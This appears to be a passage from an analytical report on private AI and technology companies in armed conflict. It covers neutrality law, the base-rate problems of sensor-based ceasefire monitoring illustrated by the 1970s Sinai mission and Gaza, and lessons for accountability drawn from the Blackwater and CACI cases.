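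Switzerland, by contrast, applied neutrality law after its government found on 13 March that a war existed between Iran and the United States and Israel. It refused two American requests to fly over the country and approved three, for a maintenance flight and two transport aircraft, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland refuses two US requests for flyovers linked to Iran war*. The Swiss Federal Council then announced in *Iran conflict* (2026) that it would issue no new licences for exporting war materiel to any of the three countries. Officials would regularly review exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A Swiss company selling AI analysis to one of their armies would probably come under that review. If its software counted as war materiel, the sale could not go ahead.

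### A company that blocks one side

Companies often refuse one belligerent and serve the other. Vantor, formerly Maxar, told the Washington Post that it sells no imagery to Chinese entities and, during conflicts, limits requests for images of areas where American and allied forces are operating. China in Space reported that Vantor and Planet Labs stopped publishing images of the region during the Iran war at the US government's request. None of this raises a question of US neutrality, because the United States was fighting the war.

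Suppose a company in a neutral country closes an invading army's accounts and keeps serving the defenders. The government's duty depends on what the company provides. If it sells models as products, the government can leave it alone. If it provides something closer to a communications network, as Starlink does, the second half of Article 9 requires the government to ensure that the company treats both sides equally. An AI model that soldiers use through the company's cloud has features of both. A sensible reading would limit the duty to services that carry other people's messages, because those are what the article names. If the duty covered every online service, a neutral government would have to make a company do targeting work for an army that the company had refused on principle to serve.

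The government has less freedom than the company. If it orders the cut-off, or bans AI exports to only one army, the restriction is an act of the state, so Article 9 requires it to restrict the other side too. The same rule covers many ordinary sanctions, unless the United Nations Security Council has required them or the law lets a neutral state favour the victim of an attack.

### Aid to the victim of aggression

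The second of those exceptions is called qualified neutrality. Its supporters argue that because the United Nations Charter banned aggressive war in 1945, other states no longer have to treat the attacker and the attacked alike. The United States holds this view. Tang cites Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German scholar who called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a "game changer" for the doctrine, and Schmitt, who found that analysis convincing. Others go further and treat neutrality as optional.

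Tang rejects both positions, arguing that every state outside a war must start out neutral, whatever it thinks of the two sides, and may depart from neutrality only when the Charter imposes a different duty or a recognised legal excuse applies. Tang also cites Pearce Clancy and Raul Pedrozo. Clancy found that the United States had not used qualified neutrality to justify any breach since the Second World War, and Pedrozo suspects that governments use it to make a political choice look like a legal right.

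In practice, it is hard to decide who the aggressor is. The Security Council could do so with authority, but Russia, China and the United States are among the five states that can veto its decisions. When the Council does not decide, each government judges for itself. Most Western governments regard Ukraine as the victim and arm it. Redaelli and Bultrini report that international lawyers have strongly rejected the American case for attacking Iran. If they are right, qualified neutrality would let China openly send Iran satellite images, by the same reasoning that lets the United States send them to Ukraine.

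Tang's rule of strict neutrality avoids this, but it would have barred governments from arming Ukraine. Equal treatment also tends to favour a large invader, which usually starts with more weapons. The case for a narrow exception is strong when the aggression is as plain as Russia's was. This debate gives an AI company little guidance, because its lawyers cannot know in advance which view its own government, or the enemy's, will take.

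### What the wronged belligerent may do

A belligerent whose enemy is using neutral territory can protest, demand that the host state stop it, and claim compensation, as the United States did over the Alabama. It can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the host, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force.

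Lawyers disagree about when a belligerent may use force in response to a violation of neutrality. The older law allowed such self-help. Kudrin quotes a modern expert manual on air and missile warfare that allows a belligerent to use force against a serious violation if it has no "feasible and timely alternative", but only as much as it needs to end the violation. A US Navy handbook similarly allows a belligerent to attack enemy forces in neutral waters when the neutral state cannot or will not remove them. According to Britain's manual, however, the traditional law of neutrality has largely been superseded by the UN Charter, which bans force on another state's territory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

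Redaelli and Bultrini apply the Charter strictly. If a Gulf state merely lets American forces use its bases for support, Iran may respond with countermeasures but not missiles, because the host has not carried out an armed attack. On this view, an Iranian strike would itself violate the Charter, and if it was serious enough, the host could use force in self-defence. Iran invokes self-defence and claims that any territory used to support its attackers is a legitimate target. The strict view is safer for countries that host foreign companies, but it bars Iran from striking places where attacks against it are organised.

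A data centre is one of the weaker cases for self-help, even under the older rule. The host government can order the operator to close an account, which is much easier than expelling an army. The attacker would therefore first have to identify the military customer and give the host a chance to act. There is no public sign that Iran did this before it struck Amazon's buildings in March. Hacking the servers instead would not avoid the problem, because belligerents may not exercise their rights of war by cyber means in neutral territory either, according to CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

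## Private companies and AI in ceasefire monitoring

A company can take sides in a war without breaking the law of neutrality, but helping to monitor a ceasefire requires impartiality, which means judging both parties by the same standard. Palantir, whose software helps the US military choose targets, has also worked at the American-led centre that oversees the truce in Gaza.

*Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring means observing the parties and gathering information about whether they comply. Verification means assessing whether a party has met a particular term, such as a requirement to withdraw its heavy guns. Software can do much of the monitoring, but somebody has to defend the judgement reached in verification.

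### From an explosion to a finding

Suppose two armies have agreed to keep mortars out of a buffer zone, and something explodes there one night. Whether this is a violation depends first on the terms of their agreement. Kemp warns that reporting every burst of small-arms fire would be untenable, so the parties have to decide which incidents are too minor to count.

Ceasefire monitoring also requires a baseline, a record of where the troops, weapons and lines were when the truce began. In Gaza, Israeli forces pulled back to a boundary called the yellow line. +972 Magazine wrote in November 2025 that Israel held 58 percent of the territory, while an August 2026 report put the area behind the original line at about 53 percent. The gap could be due to an Israeli advance or a difference in measurement, and nobody can tell which without an agreed map.

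The explosion then has to reach a sensor, such as a microphone, a camera or a buried device that picks up vibrations. Detection software compares the signal with examples it has learned from and scores how likely it is to be a mortar rather than, for example, quarry blasting. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alert. The company that built the software usually chooses the examples and the initial threshold, and may advise on where to put the sensors.

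Identifying which party fired is harder. The sound of firing reaches different sensors at different times, which gives a rough firing position, but a position near the ceasefire line does not prove who was there. Cheap drones make identification even harder because either side, or an armed group that wants the truce to fail, can use them to stage an attack and blame another party.

Kemp suggests that AI could help to combine monitoring information in a joint centre. If a language model drafts the daily summary, the order in which it lists incidents could affect what diplomats discuss that morning. The parties and the states backing the truce decide how to respond, but they will be relying on evidence that a company's software has already filtered several times.

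### Why most alerts can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, sensors along a ceasefire line detect 10,000 events a day, of which 50 (0.5 percent) are true violations. The software catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,950 events. It produces about 47 true alerts and 199 false ones, so only about one alert in five is right.

Most of this detector's alerts are wrong because harmless events are so much more common than violations, even though most buyers would consider it accurate. The share of wrong alerts also grows as the truce improves. If violations fell to five a day and nothing else changed, the software would still raise about 200 false alerts a day, and only about one in 43 alerts would be right.

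Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. The loose and strict settings below are equally hypothetical.

| Setting | Violations caught | Other events wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 5% | About 50 | About 498 | 9% | Under 1 |
| Original | 95% | 2% | About 47 | 199 | 19% | 2 or 3 |
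| Strict | 80% | 0.2% | 40 | About 20 | 67% | 10 |

A party that plans small raids would prefer the strict setting, while one that expects to be raided would prefer the loose setting. The choice is political, so the parties should make it themselves rather than accept the company's default.

Human review removes many of the false alerts with a fairly small staff. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each of the 246 alerts a day at the original setting, the work takes 41 hours a day, or about five people on eight-hour shifts. A second detector of a different type also helps. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, more than nine in ten of the alerts that both raised would be correct. In practice, errors tend to be related, since fog that obscures one camera's view will probably obscure another's.

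CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* recommends automatic sanctions that take effect at once if Russia breaks a truce, and a trusted international body to investigate violations. The sanctions would have to wait for that body's findings. If they depended on raw alerts, the software in the example would trigger them wrongly 199 times a day.

Uneven sensor coverage can make accurate detection software unfair to one side. Suppose each side commits 50 violations a day, but most of the sensors are near side A, so they pick up 40 of A's violations and 10 of B's. If the software identifies 95 percent of the violations picked up from each side, it reports 38 by A and 9 or 10 by B, and A appears to commit about four times as many. Improving the software would not fix this, because the sensors never picked up most of the missing violations.

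### Contractors in the Sinai

In September 1975 Israel agreed to give up the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for tanks across Egypt's Sinai desert, on condition that Americans watched them. Israel did not want to rely on the United Nations, which had withdrawn its observers at Egypt's request just before the 1967 war. Egypt accepted Israel's condition, but Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, later said that "we were not particularly anxious to play this role", according to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a State Department account.

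The United States used a contractor in the Sinai mainly because Congress, soon after the Vietnam War, barred serving military and intelligence staff from operating the sensor system. The contractor, a Dallas electronics company called E-Systems, had the sensors working 28 days after construction began (Vannoni, *Sensors in the Sinai*, Sandia National Laboratories, 1998). The Sinai Field Mission opened on 22 February 1976 under a State Department director. The agreement allowed at most 200 American civilians, and the mission cost $92.7 million over the next four years.

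Between 200 and 300 sensors covered the approaches to the passes. When a sensor went off, operators in a watch station looked for the cause with a telescope or night-vision equipment. If they saw a violation, they radioed the base camp, where a State Department officer wrote and signed the report. Egypt, Israel and the UN received it at the same time, sometimes within five minutes. E-Systems helped prepare reports but did not sign them. A Joint Commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, with a UN chairman, then dealt with the violation.

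The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic, low-flying aircraft, gazelles and camels. That comes to roughly 287,000 activations by the time the system closed in January 1980, compared with 90 reported violations. If the detector from the hypothetical example had replaced the people who watched through telescopes, it would have raised more than 5,700 false alerts over the same period.

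The mission attributed 67 of the 90 violations to Israel and two to Egypt. The other 21 involved unidentified aircraft or people. Vannoni explains the imbalance partly by geography, since the sensor fields were close to Israel's zone and well away from Egypt's. This is a real example of the coverage problem, although the count does not show how many Egyptian violations the sensors missed. The imbalance did little harm because all the violations were minor and the commission resolved them easily, but it could have done much more if each violation had brought a penalty.

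The mission also kept false alarms from escalating. When Israeli small-arms practice or Egyptian construction blasting made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, the Americans explained the noise.

GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), an audit for Congress, found that the mission had met the terms set for it. Vannoni quotes the audit as judging the surveillance "of secondary importance to the actual American presence". Egypt and Israel also wanted the arrangement to work, and they signed a peace treaty in 1979. The Sinai mission is therefore good evidence that contractors can run a monitoring system fairly, but weaker evidence that the system kept the peace.

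### Syria and the Gaza checkpoint

In Syria's civil war, private groups gathered information without an agreement between the parties. Hala Systems, a technology company with funding from Western governments, ran a service called Sentry that warned civilians of air strikes. Observers reported aircraft taking off, and software combined their reports with data from acoustic sensors to estimate where and when the aircraft would strike. The company says the warnings saved lives, which is plausible but rests on its own estimates. Flight records could also help investigators work out who had bombed a hospital. The Syrian government never agreed to the monitoring, and no joint commission existed to hear its objections.

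The Carter Center, an American peace organisation, used Palantir's software to map the armed groups in the same war. Staff began by typing details from online videos, such as a group's name, location and weapons, into a spreadsheet. A joint team with Palantir later put data from at least 3,000 videos into the company's Gotham software, according to Fortune (2016). Groups that filmed themselves were presumably easier to map, so coverage could be uneven even without sensors on the ground.

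Contractors in the Sinai only reported what they saw, but those in Gaza during the truce that began in January 2025 could stop people from driving home. The ceasefire agreement provided for a private company, chosen by the mediators in coordination with Israel, to inspect vehicles returning to the north. American and Egyptian contractors searched the vehicles for weapons at a checkpoint on the main road. Some of the Americans were armed special forces veterans. The truce collapsed in March, and the companies do not appear to have published how many vehicles they searched or what they found.

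### Palantir and Dataminr at the coordination centre

The US military opened the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, in October 2025 to help carry out President Trump's plan for Gaza. About 200 American troops worked there at first. A seating chart seen by +972 Magazine included a "Maven Field Service Representative", and presentations at the centre showed Palantir's logo and the name of Dataminr, a company that scans social media for signs of violence and other events. *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy*, Responsible Statecraft's republication of the +972 article, reports that neither company replied to questions.

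The evidence for Palantir's presence is strong. A US Army photograph from 12 November 2025 shows American and German personnel in front of a screen running Palantir software. Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said Palantir had a permanent desk at the centre and supplied the system for tracking aid deliveries. The evidence for Dataminr comes only from +972's report that its name appeared in a presentation, which does not prove that anyone used the product.

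None of these accounts shows that either company's software decides who has broken the truce. Officers could use Maven to compare Israeli positions with the agreed line, but following aid trucks is a different task. The +972 article also predicts that data from the centre will reach Israel. This is a reasonable inference, given how much intelligence the two governments have shared, but the article cites no transfer from the centre.

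According to +972, American officers at the centre watched Israeli troops in real time. Even so, Gaza's health ministry counted more than 340 Palestinians killed by Israeli soldiers in the first six weeks of the truce. This fits Kemp's warning about Ukraine that, without a way to hold violators to account, technology provides only "real-time reporting of bad behaviour, with no consequences".

In August 2026 the Board of Peace, which oversees the Gaza plan, started a new system for tracking violations. Its director-general, Nickolay Mladenov, promised, "Every verified violation will be addressed," according to *GAZA MONITORING* in The Yeshiva World, a small outlet. The article omits who verifies violations, by what method and with whose software. Later that month, Board officials accused both sides of violations (Ynet, *Trump's top Gaza official warns Israeli strikes could derail ceasefire*,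 2026). By 17 November the Board was telling the UN Security Council that the ceasefire was at risk (Arab News, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*, 2026).

The centre may since have changed. The Yeshiva World's *GAZA PLAN OVERHAUL* relayed a June report by one Israeli broadcaster, N12, that the centre would be renamed and that a planned international force would have a larger role there. It is unclear whether Palantir kept its desk.

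### Plans for Ukraine

A truce in Ukraine would require monitoring a far larger area than the 620 square kilometres the Sinai sensors covered. Kemp expects a front line of more than 1,000 kilometres with a buffer zone about 15 kilometres wide, much of it mined. That zone would be at least 24 times the size of the Sinai area.

Ukraine's allies backed a US-led monitoring system at a Paris summit in January 2026, according to Dawn's *US to lead Ukraine ceasefire monitoring* (2026). Two unnamed sources said the US military would use unmanned sensors, drones and satellites to assess possible attacks by either side (Charter97, 2026, relaying another publication). In Ukrinform's *Zelensky explaining how ceasefire can be monitored*, President Zelensky also lists satellites and drones, but adds "joint U.S.-Ukrainian intelligence" and says Washington should get full information from both Ukraine and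 Russia. Russia would still have obvious reasons to distrust a monitor that relied on joint intelligence with Ukraine.

The plan for responding to violations is stricter than anything in the Sinai. It has three phases. If a Russian violation grew into a broader attack, a response involving American forces would begin 72 hours after the first breach (The Deep Dive's *Ukraine Aligns US, Europe on Ceasefire Breach Triggers*). All public accounts of the phases appear to rely on one Financial Times report from February. If that report is right, analysts would have at most three days to determine whether the first alert was real and who was responsible.

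Russia declined a truce proposal at talks in the United Arab Emirates in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Once Again Refuses to Discuss Ceasefire in Talks With Ukraine*. In early December, Ukraine's European allies agreed on a format for negotiations that includes a working group on ceasefire monitoring. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026), citing Politico, reported that Russia had not agreed to this format.

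Any ceasefire monitoring system would probably need private companies. Kemp expects a mission might have to hire contractors with the right skills and equipment. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which monitored eastern Ukraine from 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion, relied on the makers of its long-range drones to supply pilots. The armies on the ground shot at the OSCE's cameras and drones and jammed their signals. Kemp thinks a new agreement should treat such attacks as violations in their own right.

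### Consent, evidence and immunity

Companies that monitor a ceasefire get their powers from the agreement between the parties, so the most basic requirement is that the parties consent. Egypt and Israel both accepted the American mission, and the United States promised to end it if they jointly asked. In Gaza, +972 reported in November 2025 that no Palestinian bodies had taken part in the centre's discussions about the territory's future. Palestinians therefore had little chance to object to a company or a method before it was brought in.

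Parties also need access to the evidence. Vannoni argues that both sides must receive the same data and be able to share the technology. The Sinai sensors were unclassified and simple enough for both armies to understand, but American experts filtered the information from US surveillance flights before passing it on, so the mission was not completely open. A commercial AI system is harder to share because the supplier may regard its training data as a trade secret. A party that sees only the system's alert cannot tell whether a tank or a tractor caused it.

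The agreement could solve part of this by requiring the monitor to keep the original recording, the software version and the threshold in use that day. A party that disputed a finding could then ask an independent expert to repeat the analysis. In the Sinai, E-Systems kept the paper sensor records until an incident was closed. Kemp also recommends digital watermarks on images and a record of everyone who has handled them, because a party might alter the data to hide its own violations or discredit the other side.

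An expert would still need a forum in which to present the result. The Joint Commission gave Egypt and Israel a place to argue about findings every month. A similar body could give each party a deadline for challenging an attribution and mark a finding as disputed until it ruled. Kemp notes that when monitors publish violations without saying who committed them, each side picks out the ones that seem to incriminate the other. But publishing a wrong attribution could be worse than publishing none, particularly if sanctions follow.

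The Sinai agreement made American personnel "immune from local criminal, civil, tax and customs jurisdiction". This was reasonable because they might have to report on the government whose courts would otherwise judge them. It would be less reasonable for a contractor who can stop a car or whose software can have someone detained. An agreement could keep immunity for honest reporting and still require the company to compensate people it harms by mistake. In November 2026 Israel signed an agreement on the legal status of the planned international force for Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. Contractors working with such a force need their own clear rules, because a soldier's immunity might not cover them.

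### When the monitor also arms one side

The practical case for private technology is strong. E-Systems built its system in the Sinai faster than most governments could have. Sensors work at night, when many violations happen, and can watch a minefield without anyone having to enter it. Kemp adds that instruments can help human monitors answer accusations of bias. But people are still needed to talk to villagers, negotiate access and judge what an alert means.

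A supplier that also arms one party can have an incentive to favour that party and can lose the other's trust. Palantir agreed a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024 to support "war-related missions", according to the campaign research group Who Profits. If its software wrongly cleared Israel of a violation, Palestinians would suspect the company of protecting a customer, and they might suspect it even if the finding was right. The company would also have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing the ministry, whether or not any employee acted on it.

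A rule against every supplier with a military customer would go too far, because it would exclude most of the companies that know how to do the work. The United States was Israel's main arms supplier in the 1970s, yet Egypt trusted it to watch the Sinai passes. Egypt had good reason to, since it had consented to the arrangement, received every ground report at the same time as Israel, and could raise objections in a commission with a UN chairman. Judging by what is public, Palestinians have no comparable safeguards against error at the Gaza centre. That makes Palantir's work for Israel a much more serious problem there than American arms supplies to Israel were in the Sinai.

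### Using monitoring data to choose targets

Information that proves compliance can also help plan an attack. Kemp suggests surrounding withdrawn weapons with sensors that detect any movement in or out. This reassures the other side while the truce holds, but if the truce collapses, the monitor has an up-to-date list of where a party keeps its artillery.

Aid records carry a similar risk. Drop Site News warned that details of aid sites and convoy routes could "in theory" pass into Palantir's targeting software. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The same data could also protect convoys if planners used it to mark places they must not strike, and a complete ban on sharing would prevent that use.

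No rule of international humanitarian law specifically forbids an army from using information collected to monitor a truce. Any such ban has to come from the ceasefire agreement or the supplier's contract. The OSCE learned in Ukraine that parties see little difference between monitoring and intelligence gathering, and their suspicion can endanger monitors. An employee who passed on a gun's coordinates for a planned strike could lose protection from attack, and colleagues who had not done so might be targeted by mistake.

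An agreement could require the monitor to use a separate computer system, bar staff who also work on targeting, and delete records once nobody disputes them. E-Systems destroyed most of its sensor records after 30 days. Deletion makes it harder to see trends or reopen an old case, so the parties might prefer to store sealed copies in a third country. If the same company holds the monitoring contract and a party's targeting contract, an outside auditor should also check who has opened the data, because the other party cannot see inside the company's systems.

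## What the record of private military contractors shows

The contractors who ran the Sinai sensors only watched and reported. After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States hired companies for more dangerous work, such as guarding diplomats and questioning prisoners. Some of their employees killed civilians or took part in abusing them, and victims and prosecutors spent up to two decades trying to hold someone responsible. Their cases are the best available guide to which kinds of accountability work against a company in a war, whom they work for, and how long they take.

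### The shooting at Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat whom Blackwater, a private security company, was guarding for the State Department. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Slatten* (2017) describes what happened next. The leader of a support team ignored orders to meet the main team elsewhere and took four armoured vehicles to Nisour Square, a traffic circle. The guards and Iraqi police stopped the traffic. Minutes later, a bullet hit the driver of a white Kia in the forehead. Two Iraqi policemen went to the car and signalled to the convoy to stop shooting. When the car rolled forward, the guards fired on it with guns and grenades, and then shot at people who were trying to escape. One guard radioed that the convoy was under fire, but others could find no such threat. UN Geneva (2020) reports that 14 unarmed civilians were killed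 and at least 17 wounded.

At first it was unclear whether any court could try the guards. An order left in force by the American occupation authority made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi law for work done under their contracts. American military courts were a doubtful alternative because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1957 and 1960 that trying civilians there denied them constitutional rights. Congress had extended military law to some wartime contractors in 2006, but it was unclear whether judges would accept this. American civilian courts might not have jurisdiction either, because most ordinary American criminal law does not apply abroad.

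Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) in 2000 so that federal courts could try serious crimes by civilians working for the armed forces abroad. The original version covered only the Defense Department's civilian employees and contractors, so it did not cover interrogators at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison who had worked under an Interior Department contract. In 2004 Congress extended the law to contractors of any federal agency, but only "to the extent" that their employment relates to supporting the Defense Department's mission overseas.

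The guards' lawyers argued that their clients had been in Iraq to provide diplomatic services, not military ones, Hananel of the Associated Press reported. The appeals court rejected this argument because by 2007 the Pentagon's mission included rebuilding Iraq, which was also the diplomats' job, and Blackwater had freed up army platoons that used to escort the diplomats. The Supreme Court declined to hear the guards' challenge in May 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Slough v. United States* (2018). On this reading, MEJA probably covers an AI company's engineer at a military headquarters abroad, even one who works for a subcontractor.

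A sensible reporting rule nearly ended the prosecution. The State Department required the guards to give statements right after the shooting, and under the US constitution prosecutors may not use statements the government has compelled a suspect to make. Some grand jury witnesses had relied on those statements, so a judge dismissed the case in 2009. An appeals court revived it in 2011, and a new team of prosecutors started again with a new grand jury. The time limit for charging one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter had passed, so prosecutors charged him with murder.

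In October 2014, seven years after the shooting, a jury convicted Slatten of murder and three other guards of manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. Slatten got a life sentence and the others got 30 years each. In 2017 the appeals court upheld the trial court's jurisdiction but ordered a new trial for Slatten, because his first jury had not heard a co-defendant's statement that he, not Slatten, fired first. It also found the mandatory 30-year terms unconstitutionally harsh in this case. Slatten's second trial ended in a hung jury, according to Lawfare, and a third jury convicted him.

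The other three received new sentences in September 2019, ranging from 12 years and 7 months to 15 years. Judge Royce Lamberth said at the hearing, "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square*, 2019). President Trump pardoned all four men on 22 December 2020. Jelena Aparac, who chaired a UN working group on mercenaries, called the pardons "an affront to justice". She and her colleagues argued that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to hold war criminals accountable even when they are contractors.

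The trials established in public what had happened, and the pardons did not undo that. But the pardons ended the punishment only about six years after the first verdict, and prosecutors never charged Blackwater itself over the shooting. Iraq revoked the company's licence, but its guards stayed for some time under the State Department's protection, according to *US Court Sentences Blackwater Guards Over 2007 Baghdad Massacre*, an article for Antiwar.com. Blackwater settled civil suits by Iraqi victims in January 2010 on undisclosed terms. This was much quicker than the criminal case, but a settlement does not establish fault.

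### Abu Ghraib and the case against CACI

CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib from September 2003. Detainees there suffered sexual assault, attacks by dogs, long periods in painful positions and threats to their families. According to the *Legal Report April 2026* from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, CACI learned in October 2003 that detainees were being abused and did nothing to stop it.

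Three former Abu Ghraib prisoners sued CACI in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over certain violations of international law. Their case survived more than 25 motions to dismiss and seven appeals, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them. It is the only lawsuit by victims of American torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to reach trial.

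The first trial, in April 2024, ended without a unanimous verdict. That November a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, upheld the verdict in March 2026 over one judge's dissent.

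In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international norms. At most, the ruling left claims for three offences recognised by eighteenth-century English law: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. CACI's opponents argued in response that their case resembled piracy because the company had pursued profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. The Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

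The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), reversing the judgment on 28 August and ordering the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery at sea and that the plaintiffs had never alleged it. The court did not question the jury's findings about what CACI had done. The three plaintiffs could in principle still sue on another legal basis, but the abuse happened more than twenty years ago, so time limits would be a serious obstacle.

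On 30 November 2026 they asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. Their chances look poor, because they need the court to read an exception broadly only months after it set out to close the statute to modern claims. After 18 years of litigation, they have had a public hearing but have no judgment to collect. Former detainees who settled with another contractor, L-3 Services, did better financially. In 2012, 71 of them received $5.28 million, about $74,000 each, over the conduct of translators the company had supplied to American forces.

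Lawsuits may lead some contractors to raise their prices rather than take more care. After the Supreme Court let a wounded soldier sue the contractor Fluor in April 2026, a lawyer for contractors predicted that firms without other protection would add the cost of the risk to their prices (Bloomberg Law, *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, 2026).

### The standards written after Iraq

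In September 2008, a year after the shooting at Nisour Square, 17 states including the United States and Iraq agreed on the Montreux Document. Switzerland and the Red Cross led the work on the document, which restates the existing legal duties of states that hire contractors, states where contractors work and states where contractors are based. It also lists more than 70 good practices, such as licensing companies, checking their past conduct and making sure courts can try their staff. Nearly 60 states now support it.

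The document creates no new legal obligations and has no court or inspectors, so each government decides how far to follow it, though the existing legal duties it restates are still binding. Its influence is easiest to see in later standards and national laws. It is much harder to tell whether it prevented any abuse, because the American presence in Iraq shrank over the following years, and fewer armed guards would mean fewer shootings even without the document.

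The 2010 International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers applies to companies rather than states. Companies that join agree to vet and train their staff, limit their use of force, report incidents and give victims a way to complain. Since 2013, ICoCA, a Geneva association run jointly by governments, companies and civil society groups, has certified and monitored members and handled complaints. It can suspend or expel a member, but it cannot imprison anyone or order a company to pay damages.

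The Code has more force where a government makes it compulsory. Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign it, and the US State Department made ICoCA membership a condition of its main contract for guarding diplomats. A company that depends on such contracts has a strong reason to stay in good standing. This is evidence that the Code can affect who gets work, but it doesn't show that the Code reduces harm. Lamberth noted in 2019 that Blackwater's guards already had orders to shoot only in self-defence, so a similar rule in a code would not have stopped them by itself.

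MEJA is the only one of these rules under which anyone can go to prison. Federal prosecutors enforce it against individuals, and the Nisour Square convictions show that it can work in a difficult case. But the prosecutors in that case had to persuade a jury that guarding diplomats supported the Pentagon's mission, and MEJA would still not cover a contractor whose work for another agency did not support that mission.

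### Why almost nobody is a mercenary

Critics often call private military companies mercenaries, but hardly any of their employees meet the legal definition. Under Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a person is a mercenary only if they meet six conditions. They must have been recruited specially to fight in an armed conflict, and they must take a direct part in hostilities. Their main motive must be private gain, with a promise of much higher pay than comparable soldiers get. They must not be a national of a party to the conflict or a resident of territory that a party controls. They must not belong to a party's armed forces, and they must not have been sent by an outside state on official duty as a member of its own forces.

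The Blackwater guards failed at least two of these conditions for being a mercenary, because they were citizens of a country that was fighting in Iraq and the company had hired them to protect diplomats. An employer can avoid the definition by describing a job as guarding, and an army by enlisting the recruit. Motive is also very hard to prove. Even a person who meets every condition only loses the right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war, which is not itself a punishment. A 1989 UN treaty makes it a crime to recruit or use mercenaries, but it keeps most of these conditions, and the United States has not joined it.

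An engineer at an American AI company is even further from the definition of a mercenary. In any war the United States is fighting, American engineers fail the nationality condition, and foreign engineers who live in California fail the residence condition. Their employers hired them to write software, and most never take a direct part in hostilities. High pay is about the only condition they would meet. The company itself cannot be a mercenary, because the definition covers only individuals.

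### An AI developer compared with a security contractor

The table compares the companies in Iraq with a developer whose model an army uses for planning.

| | Security contractor in Iraq | AI developer | Does the rule carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in the war zone | Guards and interrogators worked there | Staff mostly stay at home | MEJA covers only the few who work abroad |
| Use of force | Guards carried and fired weapons | Soldiers fire, sometimes on software's advice | No, because staff use no force |
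| Contact with victims | Face to face | None | Complaints procedures do, if victims can learn whose model the army used |
| Licensing | Iraq could revoke a licence | Needs no licence from the country under attack | Only through the states that host or hire the company |
| Vetting | Checks and training for each guard | Clearances for staff and tests for each model | Yes, if the tests cover what the army will use the model for |
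| Incident reporting | Guards gave statements at once | On a sealed network, only the military has the records | Yes, if the military shares them |
| Number of clients | Few, mostly governments | Very many, mostly civilian | Buyers' conditions do, but one contract gives less leverage |

Rules that depend on finding the person who did the harm are the hardest to transfer to AI developers. Prosecutors in the Blackwater case could match individual guards to deaths. The jury convicted Paul Slough of 13 counts of voluntary manslaughter, Evan Liberty of eight and Dustin Heard of six. Nobody could attribute the deaths at the school in Minab to individuals in this way, because the error built up over years through several people's work. Even if a language model had helped to choose the site, the engineers who trained it would probably not have known the school existed.

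MEJA would not help, because it lets courts try existing offences committed abroad but does not make supplying bad software an offence. An engineer at a headquarters overseas could face trial for knowingly helping to attack a school. But if a model made a mistake that no employee intended, foresaw or recklessly ignored, prosecutors could not charge anyone at the company.

The claim against CACI comes closer to working against an AI developer. Because it alleged a conspiracy, the three men had to prove that people at the company had joined in a plan to abuse prisoners, but not that a CACI interrogator had personally hurt them. Software cannot join a conspiracy, however, and an engineer who builds a general-purpose model has not agreed to anyone's mistreatment. CACI also knew about the abuse within weeks of its interrogators' arrival, while Anthropic had no comparable way to learn how the military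 was using Claude.

Better records would solve part of this problem. Prosecutors could use logs that software makes automatically without the difficulty that delayed the Blackwater trials, which arose from statements the government had forced out of suspects. The military would have to keep the questions, the answers and the model version, and let an independent investigator see them. It might refuse, citing secrecy. CACI complained that the Army had withheld evidence in its case as state secrets, leaving it to defend itself "with both hands tied behind its back". The secrecy would probably be worse in a case about targeting, and it could hurt victims as much as the company.

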